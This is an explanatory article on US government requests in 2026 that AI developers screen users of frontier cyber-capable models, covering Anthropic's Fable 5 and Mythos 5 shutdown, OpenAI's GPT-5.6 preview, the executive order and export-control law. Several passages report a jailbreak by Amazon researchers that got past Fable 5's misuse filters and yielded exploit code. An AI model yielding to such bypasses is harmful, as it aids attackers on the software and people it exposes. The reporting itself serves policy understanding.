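# Government-requested screening of users before access to a new AI model

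## What does it mean to screen the users of an AI model?

User screening means checking who a person or organisation is, and why they want to use an AI model, before giving them access. Developers often do this for their own reasons. In government-requested screening, they do it because a state asked, and the state may see the names, set the criteria or approve each user. The practice mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It became a public controversy in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to about 20 customers.

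Concern about computer security prompted both moves. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, traced this concern to Anthropic's warning earlier that year that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so a developer that wants to help only with repairs has a reason to check who its users are.

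### How people reach a model

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning that customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a data centre, where the model runs, and get answers back.

Most people use an AI model through an app, such as a chatbot on a phone. Businesses and programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Each request carries a secret key that identifies the account. Others go through a cloud company that resells access. Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, offered access to the first release of GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks fine-tuning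 as broader access than ordinary API use, but customers still don't receive the model's weights.

Every request comes from an account and runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and user screening depends entirely on this. The developer can refuse an account, open it for one model and not another, cap its use, or close it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) compared ways of releasing models and found that API access lets a developer track users, watch for risky behaviour and limit how fast anyone sends requests. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the usual tools: API keys, authentication, caps on requests, and know-your-customer (KYC) checks for users with high output needs. A KYC check verifies a customer's identity and assesses the risk the customer poses.

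Controlling accounts doesn't fully control who uses the model, though. Users can share a password or a screen, as Solaiman pointed out, and one corporate account may serve thousands of employees. When a reseller sells access, the reseller may know who the end customer is while the developer does not.

Screening also depends on what the developer has asked its users. Anthropic received the order about foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it would disable both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that the company could not block foreign nationals alone at short notice. A developer can easily switch off a hosted model, but sorting its users by citizenship is hard if nobody recorded their citizenship when they signed up.

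Developers have none of this control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users run the model on their own computers, so no request passes through the developer and there is no account to close. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can then copy the model, alter it, host it themselves or pass it on, all out of the developer's sight. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded. A developer can require a name before the download, which Solaiman considered a real but unreliable barrier, since a single approved user can send the file to somebody else.

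A leak of the model's weights has much the same effect. In 2022 the company Stability AI at first offered only hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Screening therefore works only if the developer can keep its weights secret. It also doesn't cover the best open-weight models, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates are six months to a year behind the best closed models.

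### Testing, filtering and screening

Reports from the summer of 2026 used words like "vetting" and "review" for quite different safeguards. O'Brien, for instance, wrote of an "unprecedented government vetting of AI products" in a story about which customers could use them. A government can examine a product without examining its customers, and vice versa.

In pre-release testing, people from the company, outside firms or a government agency try to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about this kind of testing. It calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capability to determine which systems are above the government's threshold and so count as covered frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers may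 then give agencies access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", the order's term for organisations chosen for early access. The review is voluntary and does not by itself require anyone to check users.

Filtering examines what passes between the user and the model, and it can work without the user's name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this process for the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests. Misuse classifiers, software that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, then assess the output as the model produces it. If a classifier flags a serious case, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. If the answer fails that review, the system withholds it.

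Screening examines the user, which helps because filters can't always tell a legitimate request from a malicious one. A request to find a vulnerability in a piece of code can read the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from a gang that wants to extort the hospital. OpenAI concedes that defensive and offensive work can look alike at first and that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users. Knowing who is asking adds information that the text of the request lacks. But screening happens before access is granted, so it does nothing about an approved customer who later turns to crime or loses an API key to a thief. The developer still needs filters and monitoring for those cases.

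In practice the three overlap. Suspicious requests to GPT-5.6 can trigger a review of the whole account, so a filter on requests can contribute to a decision about a user. Testing and screening also happened at the same time. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, ran further tests on GPT-5.6 during OpenAI's limited preview, a first release open only to selected customers. The preview allowed time for these tests before the model reached general availability, release to anyone who accepts the developer's ordinary terms, in July.

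The Anthropic case went through all three in turn. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The filters were strict enough that users complained. The government then learned of what it believed was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters, and responded with a limit on users. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance, arguing that the flaws it exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

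Whoever was right about that, the order was poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American. The order makes more sense if the government feared foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in the government's letter, one of which was a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

### How far the state is involved

"The government is screening AI users" can describe anything from a courtesy notice to a ban. These possibilities are easier to compare when ordered by how much the state decides.

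1. **The developer screens by its own rules.** When OpenAI vetted applicants for a cybersecurity model in April 2026, government applicants went through the same process as commercial ones, a source told Axios for *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).
2. **The developer tells the government who its users are.** OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".
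3. **The developer applies criteria the government set.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies refuse computing power above a regulatory threshold to any customer whose identity they have not verified.
4. **The government approves each name.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", Quartz reported.
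5. **The government bars a class of people.** The order of 12 June shut every foreign national out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside the United States or abroad, Anthropic's own employees included.

The example on rung 3 is the weakest of the five because it is only a proposal and covers computing power rather than finished models. The closest existing US rule is probably the export rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which a developer could in principle apply to its customer list. The lack of a stronger example matters because rung 3 is the one where applicants could read the criteria beforehand and work out whether they qualify. Name-by-name approval needs no written rule, and a ban on a class of people relies on a very blunt one.

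GPT-5.6 appears on two rungs because accounts of it differ. OpenAI's announcement says that it *shared* the partners' participation. Its executives went further in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, saying that the company sends the government a list and gets feedback on it. They could not explain how the White House was approving customers. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. These statements may all be literally true, because feedback on a list amounts to approval if the company drops whoever the officials object to, even if nobody calls it approval.

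How much the state decides is also separate from whether the developer could have refused. OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position. Yet two weeks after the ban, the Commerce Department let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" by exempting them from a licence requirement. The state then had about the same say over who could use each company's model, though OpenAI was acting on a request and Anthropic was under a legal order.

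Limited release of AI models began as a developer's own idea, and for years developers did it without any government request. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version for fear that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), as updated that May, described two methods. "Staged release" meant publishing larger versions step by step, so that people had time to study each one. "Partnership-based sharing" meant giving the largest versions early to selected partners in AI and security research, which was effectively user screening. No government had asked for either, and OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. In November 2019 it published the full model, including the weights,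 and could no longer control who used it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the restricted releases of 2026 as more a consolidation of this practice than a break with it. That seems right about the companies, but the government's involvement is new.

### What to ask of any such scheme

The developer, the state or a third party could choose a model's first users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board", partly because outside auditors who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A company that depends on a government for its place on a list of approved users could hesitate in the same way.

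Screening also requires a rule for choosing who gets access. RUSI asks whether anyone has published the criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused. In the United States, these questions were still unanswered well into the autumn. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, while companies struggled to understand the programme. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that in mid-October the government had still not published its framework, and that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

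OpenAI complied, but complained that this kind of screening keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Those people can at least say what they are missing. If the screening let the wrong user in, the harm would fall on whoever that user attacked. The victims would have had no say in the decision and might never learn which model was involved.

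## What did the US government ask of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026?

Anthropic set the first limits on who could use these models. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software, even in open-source code that human experts had searched for decades. The model could also link several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic withheld it from general release and set up a scheme, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), for selected organisations to use Mythos to secure critical software.

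On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and more or less announced a cyber weapon. He also granted, in remarks that O'Brien quoted, that there was "some truth to it".

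### Officials see the first lists

The government was looking at lists of Mythos users well before June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave access to 12 American technology and finance companies, then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted to use Mythos to check their own code. Some weeks before the June crisis, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

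That was already close to rung 4 of the ladder, where the government approves each name, although Anthropic had chosen to restrict the model and had drawn up the list itself. Trouble started when the company told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page mentions an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, which is close to the two batches combined.

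One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan took this from the Washington Post, and a source close to Anthropic told them the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications firm, which it quickly did. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

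So officials had a reason to worry about who was using Mythos that had nothing to do with how well its filters worked.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, did not answer certain requests about cybersecurity and biology and instead passed them to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The other version, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

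The government knew that the launch was coming, according to two accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that it had given notice several times and that officials did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had approved the release.

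Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios found that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

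Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. In all three accounts, officials first sought a fix or a withdrawal that would apply to Americans as well as foreigners, rather than asking Anthropic to screen its users.

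That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

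Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models. The public learned of the jailbreak from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which told customers that the letter contained no specifics and that the company understood the cause to be a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. It wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

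At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order followed Amazon's report and disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company maintained that much weaker models could do the same.

The eventual settlement addressed the jailbreak with a better filter for one model, and the fear of foreign intelligence services with a list of users for the other.

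Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offered a third explanation, that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The earlier demand for withdrawal supports the claim that officials wanted the model off the market, as does an official's remark, which Transformer took from Axios, that it had to stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was ready. It is harder to tell whether Lutnick knew in advance that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones.

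The decision was quick. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

### GPT-5.6 opens to about 20 customers

OpenAI was already talking to the administration about its next model when Anthropic's model went offline. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a few partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had acted on Fable 5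 three days after its release.

On 24 June Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, though his own department had skipped an interagency review before acting against Anthropic twelve days earlier. Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview on 24 June and followed up with a memo the next day.

The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, through the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the restriction. The company judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of the level those rules call "Cyber Critical". In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

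OpenAI also cited its own caution as a reason for a phased release, writing that benchmark thresholds could not capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It might therefore have staged the launch in some form without being asked. Altman's memo suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen this form, since he wrote that he had told the government the approach was "not our preferred long term model".

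Over the next two weeks, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be generally available two days later. It also immediately began widening preview access worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Access was therefore limited to about 20 customers for less than two weeks. OpenAI had said the list would grow even sooner, in the week after launch (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

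Accounts differ on whether the government cleared the release of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government had given a "green light". *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (Reuters, 2026) repeats this but notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it. According to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), OpenAI also used the phrase "green light". A White House official disagreed, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted."

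Altman's description of the talks suggests that officials influenced the outcome. He told CNBC on 9 July that Lutnick, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part. According to Quartz's summary, government reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. OpenAI made "many changes", but Altman did not describe any of them. He approved of government testing in general, "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

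### Who chose the 20?

There are four accounts of how much say the government had over GPT-5.6's first customers, and they imply different rungs of the ladder.

| Account | Where it comes from | Rung it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The partners' "participation has been shared with the government" | Public announcement by OpenAI | 2: the developer tells the government who its users are |
| OpenAI shares names and the government gives feedback | OpenAI, as reported by Roytburg and Nolan | 2 or 4, depending on what OpenAI did after bad feedback |
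| The government is "approving access customer by customer" | Altman's staff memo, as reported by The Information | 4: the government approves each name |
| Decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" | A White House official, speaking to Axios in July | 1 or 2: the developer decides, whether or not it tells the government |

The memo deserves the most weight because Altman was explaining to his own staff why most customers would have to wait, and he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role. Roytburg and Nolan also reported that OpenAI itself described the first users as customers the government had approved. The public wording sounds much milder.

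The White House statement is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo. The official was answering a question about the general release and may not have had the preview's customer list in mind. But the "scope" of a release would normally include who gets the model first. If the official meant that too, the statement contradicts the memo, unless OpenAI was free to ignore the feedback it received.

Rung 4 is the best reading of how the preview worked in practice, but the public doesn't know who the customers were, what officials looked for, which office read the names, or whether anyone ever rejected one. The last unknown matters most because, if officials approved every name that OpenAI sent, the company in effect chose its own customers while the government watched.

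### Mythos 5 and Fable 5 return

On 26 June, hours after the GPT-5.6 preview opened, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

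This is the clearest case of name-by-name approval in the affair, because the names were attached to an official letter and nobody disputes who had the final say. Two weeks after barring all foreigners, the government also changed the test for access from nationality to employer. The exemption covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself. A French engineer at a listed American bank, for example, could now use Mythos 5, which the order of 12 June had forbidden.

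Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards and Fable 5 was the version Anthropic had made safer for the public. The government could inspect a list of Mythos 5's users, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the filters that Amazon's researchers had got past.

Fable 5 became available again after Anthropic changed those filters. The company trained a new misuse classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards as well as the new, their view seems hard to reconcile with the shutdown, which began because of the old ones.

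Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and confirmed it publicly on X, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recounted. Fable 5 was available worldwide from the next day. In return, Anthropic made three commitments, which the law firm Spencer Fane set out in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

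- to look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

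Neither version mentions handing over a list of Fable 5's users. The closest term is the promise to report malicious activity, since a useful report might have to identify the account behind it. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the specific terms are still secret, so the deal may include others. Lutnick also kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

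Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to a list of organisations even after the controls ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. On 9 July, Quartz described access as limited to a narrow set of American organisations. Some of the foreign partners still waiting in July had presumably been on the list of 111 that the administration approved in May, so that approval evidently did not guarantee later access.

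### From August to December

Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders on 21 August 2026, when it made the model available inside its Claude Security product and announced plans to bring it to partners' defence tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, a trusted access programme (a developer's scheme for giving verified users capabilities withheld from others). Security teams could now apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing members moved into the level called Specialized Access. Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists can use a later model, Mythos 5.2, through trusted access programmes.

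As Anthropic describes it, this is rung 1, where a developer screens users by its own rules. Project Glasswing also appeared to outsiders to work that way in April, but within weeks officials were reviewing its lists. Anthropic's description alone is therefore not enough to rule out that the government also sees the names.

The same difficulty affects the big autumn launches. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and presented it as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). It again gave users access in stages, according to Ruberry (2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Microsoft first offered Astra to its cloud customers through a Limited Access Program, announced the same day (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

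Astra's staged launch resembles what happened in June, but it is weak evidence of a government request, because companies also ration new models when they are short of computing power. OpenAI, for example, limited a very fast version of GPT-5.6, running on chips from the company Cerebras, to selected customers while it added capacity. Without some sign that officials asked for it, Astra's rollout can't count as government-requested screening. It is equally unclear whether officials asked to see user lists for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released by mid-November.

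Altman guessed in July that the process would be "much smoother" for OpenAI's next model. A smoother process could mean that officials stopped asking for names or that OpenAI got better at supplying them. It was not clear that the government had lost interest in early users, since companies were still trying to join its trusted-partner programme in the autumn.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic would voluntarily pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, Anthropic had protested the recall of a model over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that if that standard were applied to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

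The differences between the June order and the November pause help reconcile the two positions. The June order took away a product that customers were already using, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The November pause applies to models that the public does not yet have, and Anthropic can end it at any time. The pause also treats all members of the public alike, so nobody has to prove their nationality or employer. However, it covers only general release, so Anthropic will still have to decide who gets access if it shares a newer model outside the company before the pause ends.

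## Can a developer refuse, and what limits the government?

On paper, a developer can refuse. Executive Order 14409, which set up the trusted-partner programme, makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. But the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company overnight, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers the use of a hosted AI model, so a developer that turns down a request can't be sure how the government could lawfully respond.

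### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the release of frontier models. Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop the classified cyber test and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to share very little.

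The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, in charge of judging commercial products. Developers also may not know in advance whether their models will qualify. Officials have a reason for secrecy, since publishing the test could show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous.

Under clause (b), the same departments had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers:

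- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who will get the model early.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House dropped plans to sign that version in May because of concerns that it would slow American companies down, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

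The 30-day limit applies only to the government's own access before trusted partners get theirs. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can then remain the model's only users. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in limited preview for less than two weeks, but the order would also have allowed a six-month preview.

The provision on selecting partners also lacks detail. It uses the word "collaborate" without specifying who decides when a company and the officials disagree about a proposed partner. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need covered models. A rural hospital could reasonably guess from this that it is eligible, but it could not work out how to apply, what it would have to prove or when to expect an answer. Officials could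 reject it without explaining why, and the order provides no appeal.

Under clause (c), the disclaimer, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it limits only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer can't win in court simply by showing that officials ignored the disclaimer.

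### The framework finished in August

The White House met its deadline, according to an official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August White House staff went through the finished framework with a larger group of companies but did not publish it. The order requires secrecy for the cyber test but not for the framework. The official did not claim the framework was classified, saying only that officials don't "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and when Conner wrote about it in October.

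Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people briefed at the August meetings. They told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They also said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also cited three people who said open-weight models were exempt.

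That exemption makes sense given the limits of screening, but it also lets a developer escape the framework by publishing its model's weights. The leading American companies have strong commercial reasons not to do this with their best models, though the framework does nothing to discourage it.

During the government's 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, few employees would have access, and detailed logs would record who used it. These logs cover people who handle the model before release, so they guard against leaks and have little to do with vetting customers. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives more realistic results, but any delay then postpones sales.

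The rules for choosing trusted partners remain unknown, including whether foreign governments can qualify. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) criticised the framework's secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on a left-right coalition that wanted the framework made public. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the partner rules than for the cyber test, because a bank could learn what documents to submit without learning anything about how the NSA measures a model's ability to hack.

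### How export law became a way to choose users

The government's compulsory power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so sending an email that contains such information can count as an export.

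Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California may therefore need the same licence as if it had sent them to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a green-card holder could have kept using Fable 5 under the June order, although Anthropic's summary of it referred to "any foreign national".

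BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global reported that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications.

The letter to Anthropic was of this kind. It covered releases of the models to any destination worldwide and to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A licence requirement bans access by default and lets the department make exceptions. Two weeks later, officials used this power to approve a list of organisations for Mythos 5. Export law let them choose who could use the model, although Congress had never passed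 a law on who may use an AI model.

The letter cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

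The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The same section requires consultation and public notice before the Commerce Department treats something as an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether his department had taken those steps for the models. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later said that no interagency review was required, but his statement concerns the form of the order and doesn't clearly answer the members' question about section 4817.

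Deemed exports also create work for a developer's customers. An American company might have foreign employees who use the model directly or through an internal tool. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every connection to the model and identify the foreign nationals who could use it. If the order had stayed in force and Anthropic had reopened Fable 5 to Americans only, employers would probably have had to do much of the screening.

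### Is using a model an export?

Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered whether the government might be controlling the model's weights, its answers or access to it. The legal case is different for each.

The weights are the easiest part of the model to treat as technology. But a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. It would not restrict ordinary users of a hosted model.

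Some of the model's answers might also count as technology under the export rules. If the rules control a tool for cyberattacks, an answer explaining how to build that tool could qualify, and sending the answer abroad could count as an export. This would support a ban on dangerous answers. To support a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. On this theory, how serious the jailbreak was would matter legally as well as technically.

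Access itself is the hardest part to fit into the law. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. BIS took that position in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

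The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A deemed export requires a release of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to something does not by itself reveal the technology behind it. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, source code or design.

Commerce's best reply would probably be that users can distill a model, which means training a new model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access does give away some of the technology. The essay responds that the export rules already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet handing that version to a foreigner in the United States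 is not a deemed export.

Rozenshtein thought the government had "at least a facially plausible" legal framework, while the Harvard essay and Mayer Brown were more sceptical. They differed partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which theory the government was using. The letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build, which ruled out the easiest defence of the order as written.

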